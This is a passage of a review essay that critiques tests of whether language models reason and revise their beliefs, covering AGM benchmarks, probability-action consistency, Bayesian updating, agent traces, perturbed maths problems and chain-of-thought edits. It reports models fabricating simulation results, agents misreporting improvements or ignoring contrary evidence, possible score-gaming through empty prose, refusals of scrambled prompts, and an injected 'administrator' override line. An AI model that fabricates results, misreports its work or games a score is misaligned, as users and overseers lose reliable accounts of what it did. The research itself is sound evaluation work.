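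Kalaitzidis is less strict in his own recommendations. He describes sensitivity to interrupted feedback as necessary evidence of learning through feedback, which makes his proposed experiment a necessary-condition test. His procedure also works only for claims that specify a mechanism. He acknowledges that it produces candidate tests that still need empirical checking, and he has not yet run them. His standard is more useful as a guide to improving a test, by adding versions that lower the false-pass rate, than as a condition for using one.

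### Settling the matter by definition

One can also make a pass conclusive by defining reasoning as whatever the test measures. *Bhatt Conjectures* (Bhatt, 2025) does this to stop people from changing what they mean by reasoning whenever a machine does well. Under its definition, a system reasons about a class of problems if and only if it produces a correct solution from any logically equivalent statement of the problem and remains likely to succeed when the wording or format is unlike anything in its training. For example, a system that solves a Sudoku should still solve it when someone rewrites the rules in formal logic.

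Bhatt describes these conditions in his introduction as necessary and sufficient by construction, but in his conclusion he calls them "necessary but not sufficient" for reasoning. The two statements are compatible only if "reasoning" means something different in each. The conditions are sufficient for reasoning as Bhatt defines it, but he seems to regard them as only necessary for reasoning in a fuller sense.

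People who accept the definition can disagree about whether a system meets its conditions, but not about whether meeting them counts as reasoning. The definition also requires a system to handle many forms of the same problem, so a high score on one familiar format is not enough. However, meeting the definition shows only that a model behaves as required. It leaves open the original question of whether the model draws inferences or reaches its answers in some other way.

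The conditions are also not clearly necessary for reasoning in the ordinary sense. Many people who solve Sudokus by careful inference cannot read formal logic and would fail on the rewritten rules. A tester could restrict the condition to formats the system understands, but this would bring back an auxiliary assumption that she has to check separately.

A finite test cannot establish Bhatt's version of reasoning either, because any problem can be stated in endlessly many equivalent ways. Bhatt admits that how to test them all is unsolved. For the second condition, Bhatt does not specify how high the chance of success must remain, so the tester has to choose a threshold. She also has to know what was in the training data, which developers rarely publish in full.

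## Do language models revise their stated beliefs as evidence requires?

Zhang and Li's agents had to draw one answer from one file, but a belief has to do more than produce an answer. A nurse who believes, from a thermometer reading, that a vaccine has spoiled will say so however the question is worded, refuse to inject it, and change her mind if the thermometer turns out to be broken. Researchers look for similar signs in language models by checking whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, whether they change by the right amount when evidence arrives, and whether the model's choices are consistent with them.

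### What a belief should leave behind

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the vaccine is usable and, when asked separately, 0.4 that it is not. If those probabilities are treated as betting prices, the model should be willing to pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the vaccine is usable and 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model will spend 1.10, get back 1 and lose 0.10 whether or not the vaccine is usable. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever stated probabilities break the basic axioms of probability.

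A model's probabilities can be consistent with one another at each moment and still change incorrectly in response to evidence. Bayes' rule specifies how they should change, just as it does for a tester's opinion of the model. If a reading of 15 degrees is nine times as probable when the box has warmed up as when it has stayed cold, the reading should multiply the model's odds that the box has warmed up by nine.

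People also hold beliefs without attaching probabilities to them. AGM, a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, treats a belief as something an agent either holds or does not. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) explains that the theory gives no procedure for changing beliefs. Any method that satisfies all its postulates counts as AGM revision. In the examples below, the agent starts out believing that the box never went above 5 degrees, that the limit is 8 and that the driver is experienced.

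| Postulate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. | It believes that the box stayed within the limit. |
| Success | It believes the new information. | Told that the high was 15, it believes this. |
| Inclusion | It adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new information together imply. | Told that the van was blue, it does not conclude that the driver was careless. |
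| Vacuity | If the new information is consistent with its beliefs, it keeps them all. | Told that the van was blue, it still believes that the high was 5. |
| Consistency | Its beliefs contradict each other only if the new information contradicts itself. | Told that the high was 15, it stops believing that the high was 5. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent statements have the same effect. | "Above 8" and "not 8 or below" lead to the same beliefs. |
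| Superexpansion | Learning "A and B" adds no belief that would not come from revising by A and then adding B. | Told "the high was 15 and the van was blue", it believes nothing that it would not believe after taking the two facts in turn. |
| Subexpansion | If B is consistent with the beliefs revised by A, learning "A and B" loses none of those beliefs either. | In the same case, it also keeps everything it would believe after taking the two facts in turn. |

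These postulates describe an ideal reasoner, so some are stricter than a minimal signature should be. For example, no finite system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Success is also doubtful, because it requires an agent to accept any new information. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this complete deference among the standard criticisms of the theory. An agent that hears of a reading of 400 degrees and concludes that the thermometer is broken violates Success, even though it has weighed the evidence sensibly. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) allows for such cases by distinguishing information that should change a model's beliefs from information that should leave them unchanged or be ignored.

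The postulates are based on the idea that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, but they barely enforce this when new information contradicts an old belief. On hearing that the high was 15, an agent could drop everything it had believed, even about the driver, and keep only the new reading and its consequences. This method, called full meet revision, satisfies all eight postulates.

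KaBLE, a benchmark by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, tests whether models understand what a belief is, which none of these signatures requires. In some of its questions, a user says that she believes something false and asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, but models often corrected the false claim instead, and they did better when the false belief belonged to a third person. They may have confused what someone believes with what is true, or they may have a habit of correcting errors. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether the models have beliefs. Three-year-old children usually fail tests about other people's false beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs. Passing would also be weak evidence, because a model could pass by learning how people use the word "believe".

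### Testing models against the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests seven language models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. It covers Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality, and adds Preservation, which it describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs. All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning that they usually accepted what they were told and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, changing beliefs that the new information gave them no reason to change.

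The high rates on Success are weak evidence of belief revision, because a model that agrees with whatever the user says will always pass. The failures on Preservation are more informative. AGM allows a reasoner to discard unrelated beliefs when new information contradicts an old one, as full meet revision does. The objection to doing so here is that a thermometer reading is no reason to doubt the driver's experience.

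The AGM postulates put few constraints on repeated revision, so the benchmark adds postulates proposed by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Under one of these, an agent told that the high was 15, and then that it was 6, should end up with the same beliefs as if it had been told only the second figure. The models often kept information that a later statement had withdrawn, and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

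People sometimes disagree about which revision is correct. *Belief Revision* (2024) tested about 30 models on the Belief-R dataset and found that they generally struggled to revise. The paper drew on experiments in which people withdraw a conclusion after hearing about a further condition. Suppose people are told that the clinic can use the vaccine if the box stayed cold, and that the box did stay cold. They conclude that the clinic can use it. When they then hear "if the vaccine is in date, the clinic can use it", many are no longer sure. But in strict logic, the conclusion still follows from the first two statements. A model that keeps the conclusion on an item like this may be reading the premises literally, so the tester should not count its answer as an inability to revise.

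### Do choices fit the stated probability?

A model could state perfectly coherent probabilities that have nothing to do with how it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, work out what an observer can test from only a model's stated probabilities and choices, without knowing its preferences.

Let θ be an unknown fact, such as whether a patient is ill, and x the information the model receives. The action a has utility u(a, θ), which is how good it is to take that action when the fact is θ. A near-rational agent with belief P chooses its actions with probabilities λ that maximise

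Σ λₐUₐ(x) − C(λ), where Uₐ(x) = Σ P(θ | x) u(a, θ)

The first term is the expected utility, and the second is a cost, C, that allows the agent to mix its actions instead of always taking the best one. One choice of C makes better actions more probable, while another makes the agent weigh expected utility against departing from a default habit. The class is therefore much wider than that of perfect utility maximisers. The only firm restriction is that u cannot depend on x, because otherwise an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent likes doing exactly what it did in each case.

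If the stated probability p is the belief behind a model's choices, then once p is known, the model's action must give no further information about the true state θ, such as whether a patient is ill. Suppose the model states a 30 per cent probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses illness in 40 of them. If it chose those 40 at random, about 12 would be ill. If 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the other 60, the model has used information about the illness that its stated probability leaves out.

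The second condition is that choices shift in a consistent direction as p rises. For each action, let dₐ = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), which is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill. The average of these values, weighted by how often the model takes each action, must never fall as p rises. Since the observer does not know the values, she looks for any set of dₐ values, not all equal, that satisfies the condition. This makes the test lenient, as the following invented example shows.

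| Stated probability of illness | Says healthy | Defers | Says ill | Average with values 0, 0.5, 1 | Average with values 0.75, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.675 |

This model becomes less likely to diagnose illness when its stated probability rises from 60 to 90 per cent. It fails the test with the natural values but passes with those in the last column, which describe an agent with very odd preferences about deferring.

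Yamin and colleagues prove that any near-rational agent that holds p as its belief meets both conditions. They also prove the converse, with a slightly looser requirement on C. If both conditions hold, some near-rational agent with belief p would produce exactly the same pattern of stated probabilities, actions and facts as the model. Meeting both conditions therefore makes the model observationally equivalent to such an agent, but does not guarantee that the model is one.

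They therefore describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving that the model holds the belief, and say that it would not rule out deception. A model that always stated half the probability it acted on would pass both conditions, because its statements would still contain all its information and still rise with its real estimate. As they point out, a system that stated random numbers and acted at random would meet the first condition. It would also meet the second in the weak form that the theorem uses, because its pattern of choices would never change.

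The researchers applied the tests to four medical tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. They asked for the probability of illness and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. A statistical test rejected the first condition for all 16 pairs of model and task. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers calculated how much predictions of the illness improved when they used the model's decision as well as its stated probability.

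| Model | Average improvement from knowing the action | Average margin on the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

A positive margin means that choices moved consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. The margin was clearly positive for nine of the 16 pairs and clearly negative for only one, Llama on the fever task. Llama's average margin is still higher than either GPT-5 figure, even though its stated probabilities left out much more information than those of the other models. The two conditions therefore detect different faults. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, the uncertainty range for the average improvement includes zero.

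Failing the first condition shows that the stated number does not fully summarise what the model acts on, but not that the model has no belief. Rounding alone could cause a failure, for example if a model acted on estimates of 27 and 33 per cent but reported both as 30. This may be why even the strongest models fail the test, though only by a small margin. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities can help explain a model's decisions, but that users should check them for each model and task.

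Good performance on these tests did not guarantee coherent probabilities. For example, the probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for older and younger patients, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. The language models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies did, and no model was consistently best.

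### Does evidence move probabilities far enough?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, tested updating without asking models to state any numbers. They used base models, which have learned only to predict text and assign a probability to every possible continuation. From these, the researchers read off how probable a model found each of two hypotheses, c₁ and c₂, before and after some evidence x, and how probable it found the evidence under each. They then compared two quantities:

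- expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]
- observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, when a model sees new evidence, the change in its log odds between two hypotheses should equal the log of the likelihood ratio it assigns to that evidence. Imran and colleagues computed the correlation between these two quantities across 6,460 comparisons and called it the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

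A model that always updated a tenth as much as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1, so the researchers also report the gradient, which is how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update. The gradient was below 0.5 for every model in their table, which covers the smallest and largest models of each family. For the largest Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four typically multiplied them by about two. This model updated in the wrong direction in nearly a quarter of the comparisons. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, since the gradient was lower when the model assigned the evidence text a low probability.

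These results show a trend with model size but not which models pass, because the researchers set no pass mark. The researchers also acknowledge that the probability a model assigns to a string of words may not reflect a belief that would guide action. Their largest model is tiny by the standards of late 2026, and base models answer without first writing out their reasoning.

### What changes when the model can work it out

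Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. They created ProteinWorld, a set of problems about invented proteins. The model receives a prior, the results of one or more experiments, and the average and spread of each protein's attributes. It must then give the probability of each protein, which a program can compute exactly.

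In one example with four equally likely proteins, a measurement fits Xylocorein about 29 times as well as Nebulase and practically excludes the other two. The correct probabilities are 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, favouring the right protein but much less strongly than the evidence warranted. With reasoning on, it wrote out the formula for each protein, did the arithmetic and gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033.

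The main experiment had 40 runs, each with eight proteins and six available experiments. Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than did a program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. When the researchers switched on reasoning in the three models that had it, the divergence fell almost to zero, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program throughout.

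A harder version has no exact formula, so the answer must be estimated by simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro's output identified this need, but the model could not run a simulation. In one case it described one anyway, reported made-up results and assigned a probability of 85 per cent to a protein whose correct probability was 26 per cent. Once the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its probabilities were within 0.02 of the reference for every protein.

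Earlier studies found that language models do not update by Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues found that models from 2026 still failed when they had to answer at once, but their results undermine the inference that such models lack the ability. That inference relies on the auxiliary assumption that a model had enough room to do the calculation. Gemma-4-31B is the same model with reasoning on or off, so its failures without reasoning show that this assumption was false. If a claim that models lack an ability rests on immediate answers, it should therefore be limited to immediate answers. This does not affect claims that rest on other conditions, such as the finding in *AGM-Bench* that reasoning models, which had been trained to work through problems first, handled repeated revisions badly.

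The passes in ProteinWorld also support less than the paper's title might suggest. The prompt supplies the prior and everything needed to compute the likelihoods, so the model is solving a probability exercise, which a student can do in an exam without changing her mind about anything. The researchers' other task, Twenty Questions, comes closer to testing the model's own opinions. They compared the probabilities a model gave to possible animals after several answers with those implied by its own judgement of each answer. Reasoning improved all three models substantially, though only Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for as many as ten questions.

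Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, using questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Even a small inconsistency allows a Dutch book, so these rates do not show how large the inconsistencies were.

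A model that can see its earlier answers can use arithmetic to make the next one consistent with them, without having a settled opinion. The separate conversations remove this shortcut, and the models mostly failed in them. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) had already questioned whether language models have coherent beliefs that anyone could revise. The new results fit that doubt better if "belief" means something that lasts across conversations than if it means an estimate held within one.

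### Reading the records of research agents

These exercises make it clear to the model that it has to update something, but an agent doing research has to recognise for itself when a result bears on its stated beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, with tasks ranging from operating an atomic force microscope to identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

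The researchers analysed a sample of traces, which record what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and quoted the trace to support each label. It then linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it tested. The researchers defined good and bad patterns of reasoning as arrangements of these links and counted the traces that contained each pattern.

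| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and carries on without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and designs no test for it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after a result refutes it | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

On 25 traces, the model's labels agreed with human ones 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but an expert had revised the instructions until the model's labels matched the expert's own reading, which explains some of the agreement.

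The percentages are harder to interpret than the labels. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it, so the 71 per cent figure would be a failure rate only if it were limited to traces in which a result contradicted a belief. Agents ignored evidence most often (82 per cent) in tasks with a well-defined procedure, some of which they performed almost perfectly, and least often (60 per cent) in tasks that required testing hypotheses. Some of the ignored results may therefore have been unimportant. Agents revised a belief after a refutation in 26 per cent of traces, so the behaviour is present but unreliable, and the researchers' statement that the agents "do not exhibit" the patterns of scientific reasoning is too strong.

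A trace also contains both actions that anyone can check, such as tool calls and submitted answers, and the agent's own reports of what it believes. Some failures in the study show up in the actions. One agent retrieved a list of 20 molecules that included the correct one, never consulted it and guessed. Another noted that its proposed molecule would produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the spectrum showed three, and submitted the molecule anyway. An update that is missing only from the text is weaker evidence of a failure to revise, because an agent might switch to a better hypothesis without saying so.

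*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on this distinction. An agent can state a claim in text, but only the result of an action it carried out can support or refute the claim. Most scores are the share of its opportunities that the agent took. For revision, each research idea that evidence contradicts is an opportunity, and the agent takes it by repairing the idea or explaining why it failed. An agent with no contradicted ideas gets no score, which avoids the problem with the 71 per cent.

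The researchers also consider an agent that knows how the scoring works and writes empty prose to satisfy it. It might state many trivial hypotheses, present tool output as its own insight, cite its earlier thoughts as evidence or admit errors without changing anything. None of this earns credit unless the record links it to an action. Avoiding predictions does not help either, because every experiment the agent launches counts towards the total. But it seems an agent could still pad its record by making easy predictions and actually checking them, because part of the experiment score is the share of checks that settle a stated claim for the first time. Shi and colleagues leave open how far an agent trained against their scores could raise them.

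Requiring actions does not fully solve the problem of missing text, because the method still needs the agent to state the claims that its actions test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 on the experiment measure because its records left out its reasoning, while five other models scored between 0.29 and 0.51. Shi and colleagues say that their method cannot tell whether an agent reasoned without writing it down or did not reason at all. On revision, GPT-5.6 scored 0.43 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.67, but this is poor evidence that GLM-5.2 revises better. Two runs by the same agent on the same task differed by 0.23 on average, almost as much as runs by different models (0.25).

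The clearest findings come from tasks where an independent log records whether an experiment worked. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16 per cent of the improvements that agents claimed beat their previous best result. In chip design the figure was 29 per cent, no higher than for experiments on which the agents gave no verdict. Agents in the training contest based 60 per cent of their follow-up experiments on improvements that were not real. Rerunning an unchanged experiment in that contest shifted the result by more than most of the agents' changes did. These agents responded to evidence, but they gave single noisy results far more weight than is justified under Bayes' rule.

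## What have tests of reasoning found in language models?

To revise a belief correctly, a system has to work out what the evidence implies, and most tests of reasoning in language models focus on this step. Many researchers take a problem whose answer follows from its premises and change the names, numbers or wording, because a system that works from the problem's structure should solve every version. Others edit the model's chain of thought, because a model that reaches its answer through that text should answer differently when the text changes.

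### New numbers in old problems

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic word problems, and it is so widely used that its questions may have ended up in training data. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic to test whether models could still solve the problems when the details changed. According to *LPDS* (2026), they turned 100 of the problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. Each template includes the steps of the solution, so a program can produce many versions and calculate the correct answers. For instance, a problem about Sophie, who buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and loses 5, could become one about Omar, who buys 7 boxes of 6 and loses 4.

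*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) summarises the finding that changing only the names and numbers in test questions significantly reduced models' performance. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, adds that inserting one clause that seemed relevant but was not cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

When a model scores lower after the numbers in a problem are changed, the new arithmetic may be harder, so the score does not show whether the logic or the calculation went wrong. A drop of two or three points can also be due to chance, since the standard error is about 2.2 points for a model that gets 95 of the 100 original problems right.

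Later papers disagree about what some of the harder versions contain. *LPDS* describes them as having one or two added irrelevant sentences, while *MathRobust-LV* (2025) says they need one or two extra steps. A drop in accuracy counts against reasoning if the added sentences are irrelevant, because the answer should stay the same, but anyone would make more mistakes on problems that need more steps.

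*MathRobust-LV* found that every recent model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Results for small models vary a lot. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports a score of 52.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose to 79.6 per cent after extra training on the logical relationships in problems.

### Alice's brothers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built a test on a puzzle they first made public in May 2024: if Alice has four brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers think their test gives conclusive evidence that strong models break down on simple problems, and that GSM-Symbolic does not.

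The test had four versions with different small numbers, and each was run at least 30 times. GPT-4o did best, averaging 59 per cent correct across the versions, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51 per cent and GPT-4 with 48 per cent. Most other models stayed well below 40 per cent, and many never gave a correct answer. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was nearly always right on one and almost never right on another.

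The researchers also kept the opening sentence but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that almost always failed the original puzzle did well on all three questions. The total number of girls equals the answer to the puzzle, so an inability to read the sentence, add one or count Alice as a girl can't explain the failures.

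A model that inferred the answer from the family's structure should not succeed with one pair of small numbers and fail with another. A model without that inference can still be right by coincidence. For example, if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, just repeating the number of brothers gives the correct answer. Nezhurina and colleagues found correct answers from weak models whose working was entirely wrong, but when the better models were right, their working was usually right too. The researchers call this reasoning fragile, which describes the results better than calling it absent.

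Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle, answered all four versions correctly nearly every time, but did badly on a closely related puzzle about both Alice and Bob that the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the first puzzle had entered Claude's training data. To see whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its score rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions, but it still failed the puzzle about Alice and Bob. Training on a template can therefore help a model solve the same puzzle with new numbers without helping it much on a similar one, though the experiment does not prove that this happened to Claude.

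Models that write long chains of thought did better than ordinary ones, but their scores on harder mathematics poorly predicted their scores on a version about male and female friends.

| Model | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70 per cent on average over this and two harder puzzles, and their results varied little between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two had seen similar problems. They also acknowledge that their set of variations is too narrow.

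### Newer models

Golsefid made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change. She tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small model phi4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, spelling mistakes and changes of format well. All four did badly when she appended conflicting instructions, and when a problem had an impossible premise, they calculated an answer instead of flagging it. They reliably refused to answer when essential information was missing.

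Only some of these failures bear on reasoning. If an appended line, supposedly from an administrator, overrides the task, the model's instructions have changed. A model that follows the line may be able to solve the original problem but have prioritised the wrong instruction. Failing to detect an impossible premise is more relevant, though a model might detect it and calculate anyway because the user asked for a number.

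Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the word order, mixed two problems together, or swapped words for their opposites and defined the swaps. The prompt included instructions for undoing each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient. Open-weight models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average, and up to 100 per cent on some changes.

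Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so it is an untestable result like those in CogArena. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens, which is more likely when it has to unscramble the prompt.

To avoid the need for unscrambling, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last. The earlier problems were unrelated to it, so they should not have affected the answer. The open models, including one with 120 billion parameters, were nevertheless less accurate. This is a clearer failure of invariance than the scrambled texts provide, but adding problems also lengthens the prompt and the answer, so the drop in accuracy may reflect a limit on how models use long texts.

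The strongest models of early 2026 therefore don't show the large failures of 2024, at least on these changes. How much their passes support a claim of reasoning depends on the shortcuts still available to them. Anyone can download the GSM-Symbolic templates, and the Llama experiment shows what training on a template can do. Unfamiliar scrambles are harder to prepare for, but the underlying AIME problems date from 2024 and 2025, so a model that unscrambles one may recognise it.

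### Adding up the capital of France

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could ignore the meaning of words that stood for digits. In one prompt, "what" means 3, "is" means 4, "the" means 8, "capital" means 2, "of" means 5 and "France" is a plus sign. With similar codes for the other symbols, the sum 34825 + 6071 reads "what is the capital of France", followed by a request to answer in one word. The model has to reply 40896, not Paris.

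The researchers encoded the same five sums at every level of the test and ran each ten times, giving 50 responses per model at each level.

| Correct sums | Meaningless letters | Random words | A statement | A request for a longer text | A question with a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 90% | 82% | 60% | 40% |
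| DeepSeek r1 | 96% | 90% | 82% | 60% | 40% |

Misleading meanings clearly affected GPT-4o and r1, which usually attempted the calculation but made more mistakes in it. The published figures for these two models are identical at four of the five levels, which may be a copying error. Each level also had only five sentences, so one sentence that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by 20 points. Two or three difficult sentences could therefore account for the steep falls.

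De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that their findings tend to confirm that language models "have no genuine reasoning capacities". The table does not support this conclusion, since o1 answered 247 of 250 questions correctly and v3 answered 241. If correct sums despite misleading meanings are the mark of reasoning, both models showed it nearly every time. These results do not prove that the models reason, but they cannot be counted as failures. The researchers also suggest that built-in chains of thought may make models more vulnerable. Of the models that have them, r1 did worse than v3, which has none, but o1 did much better than GPT-4o, which also has none.

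GPT-4o and r1 calculated unreliably when the symbols carried distracting meanings. To conclude that they cannot reason, one must also assume that a reasoner would be immune to such distraction. People are not immune, since they take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. However, De Leeuw and colleagues did not test people on the sums they gave the models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several human weaknesses that models share, including sensitivity to the content, order and framing of a problem.

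The article's stated question was whether models reason "in a human-like sense", but its conclusion drops the qualification. The qualification matters because a model can follow the rules of logic without reasoning like people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on conditionals in four languages. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mown. People tend to infer that he did not get the money, though in strict logic he may have got it for some other reason. Some models followed the logic perfectly, and so more closely than people did, but ignored the inference that people make.

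### Editing the chain of thought

Another group of tests checks whether a model's written chain of thought helps produce its answer, which the tests so far take for granted. Suppose a model judges the vaccine file by writing that the high was 15, the limit is 8 and the box therefore became too warm. The tester can cut the text short and make the model answer immediately, delete a sentence, change 15 to 5, or shuffle the sentences. If the answer depends on the content of the text, at least some of these edits should change the answer.

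The answer may stay the same because "no" was determined before the model began to write, or because the model detected the change from 15 to 5 and reread the file, as a careful reader would. Shuffling is an even weaker test, because the high and the limit imply the same conclusion in either order.

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that between 30 and 60 per cent of models' reasoning steps had minimal causal impact on their answers. The figures come from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a paper that its researchers later revised to cover newer models. They edited a step by slightly changing its numbers and then made the model answer immediately. Let p be the probability it gives to its original final answer. They measured two effects of the step:

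- with the earlier steps intact, p with the original step minus p with the edited step
- with the earlier steps edited too, p with the original step minus p with the edited step

The first effect shows whether the step is needed when the rest of the text supports the answer, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier steps don't. A step's score is the average absolute value of the two effects. If a step raises p from 0.70 to 0.90 in the first case and from 0.10 to 0.40 in the second, its score is 0.25.

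Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps were scattered among influential ones, and in some of them the model appeared to check its own work.

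This method can miss the importance of early steps. A model that has only just set up an equation may not yet be able to predict the final answer well, so if it has to answer immediately, it will do equally badly whether the equation is right or wrong. The step then gets a low score even if every later step depends on it. Later steps tended to score higher. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal pathway.

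They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that the model could still answer almost as well. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have needed the deleted steps to reach results that remain in the text.

A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained a model on its own shortened texts, and it then wrote less on new problems without losing accuracy. They reported a 66 per cent reduction on MATH, but their token counts fell from 732 to 488, or by 33 per cent (tokens are words or parts of words). So a third of the text was unnecessary for the retrained model, though that model may not work in quite the same way as the original.

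### Steps that matter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual reasoning steps without editing the text. They stopped a model before and after each step and let it continue 50 times from each point. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a step that checked a point's coordinates for an error raised this chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. Another step that also began by wondering about an error had no effect. Language models that read the reasoning could only partly tell which steps were consequential.

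Consequential steps were fairly rare, but more common on hard problems. Almost every answer the smaller Qwen3 models gave to an AIME problem contained at least one. On easier sets, many answers contained none. When the smallest model used its longer "thinking" mode, the share of answers that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it started to write.

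The model may have ignored its own text, but this measure cannot establish that. The probability of the final answer, measured at the first step, already takes into account the reasoning that the model has yet to write. Similarly, if a pupil always does long division correctly, she is almost certain to reach the right answer even before she starts writing. No single line raises that probability much, but she still needs to write the lines. If no step changes the probability much, this therefore shows only that the outcome was predictable.

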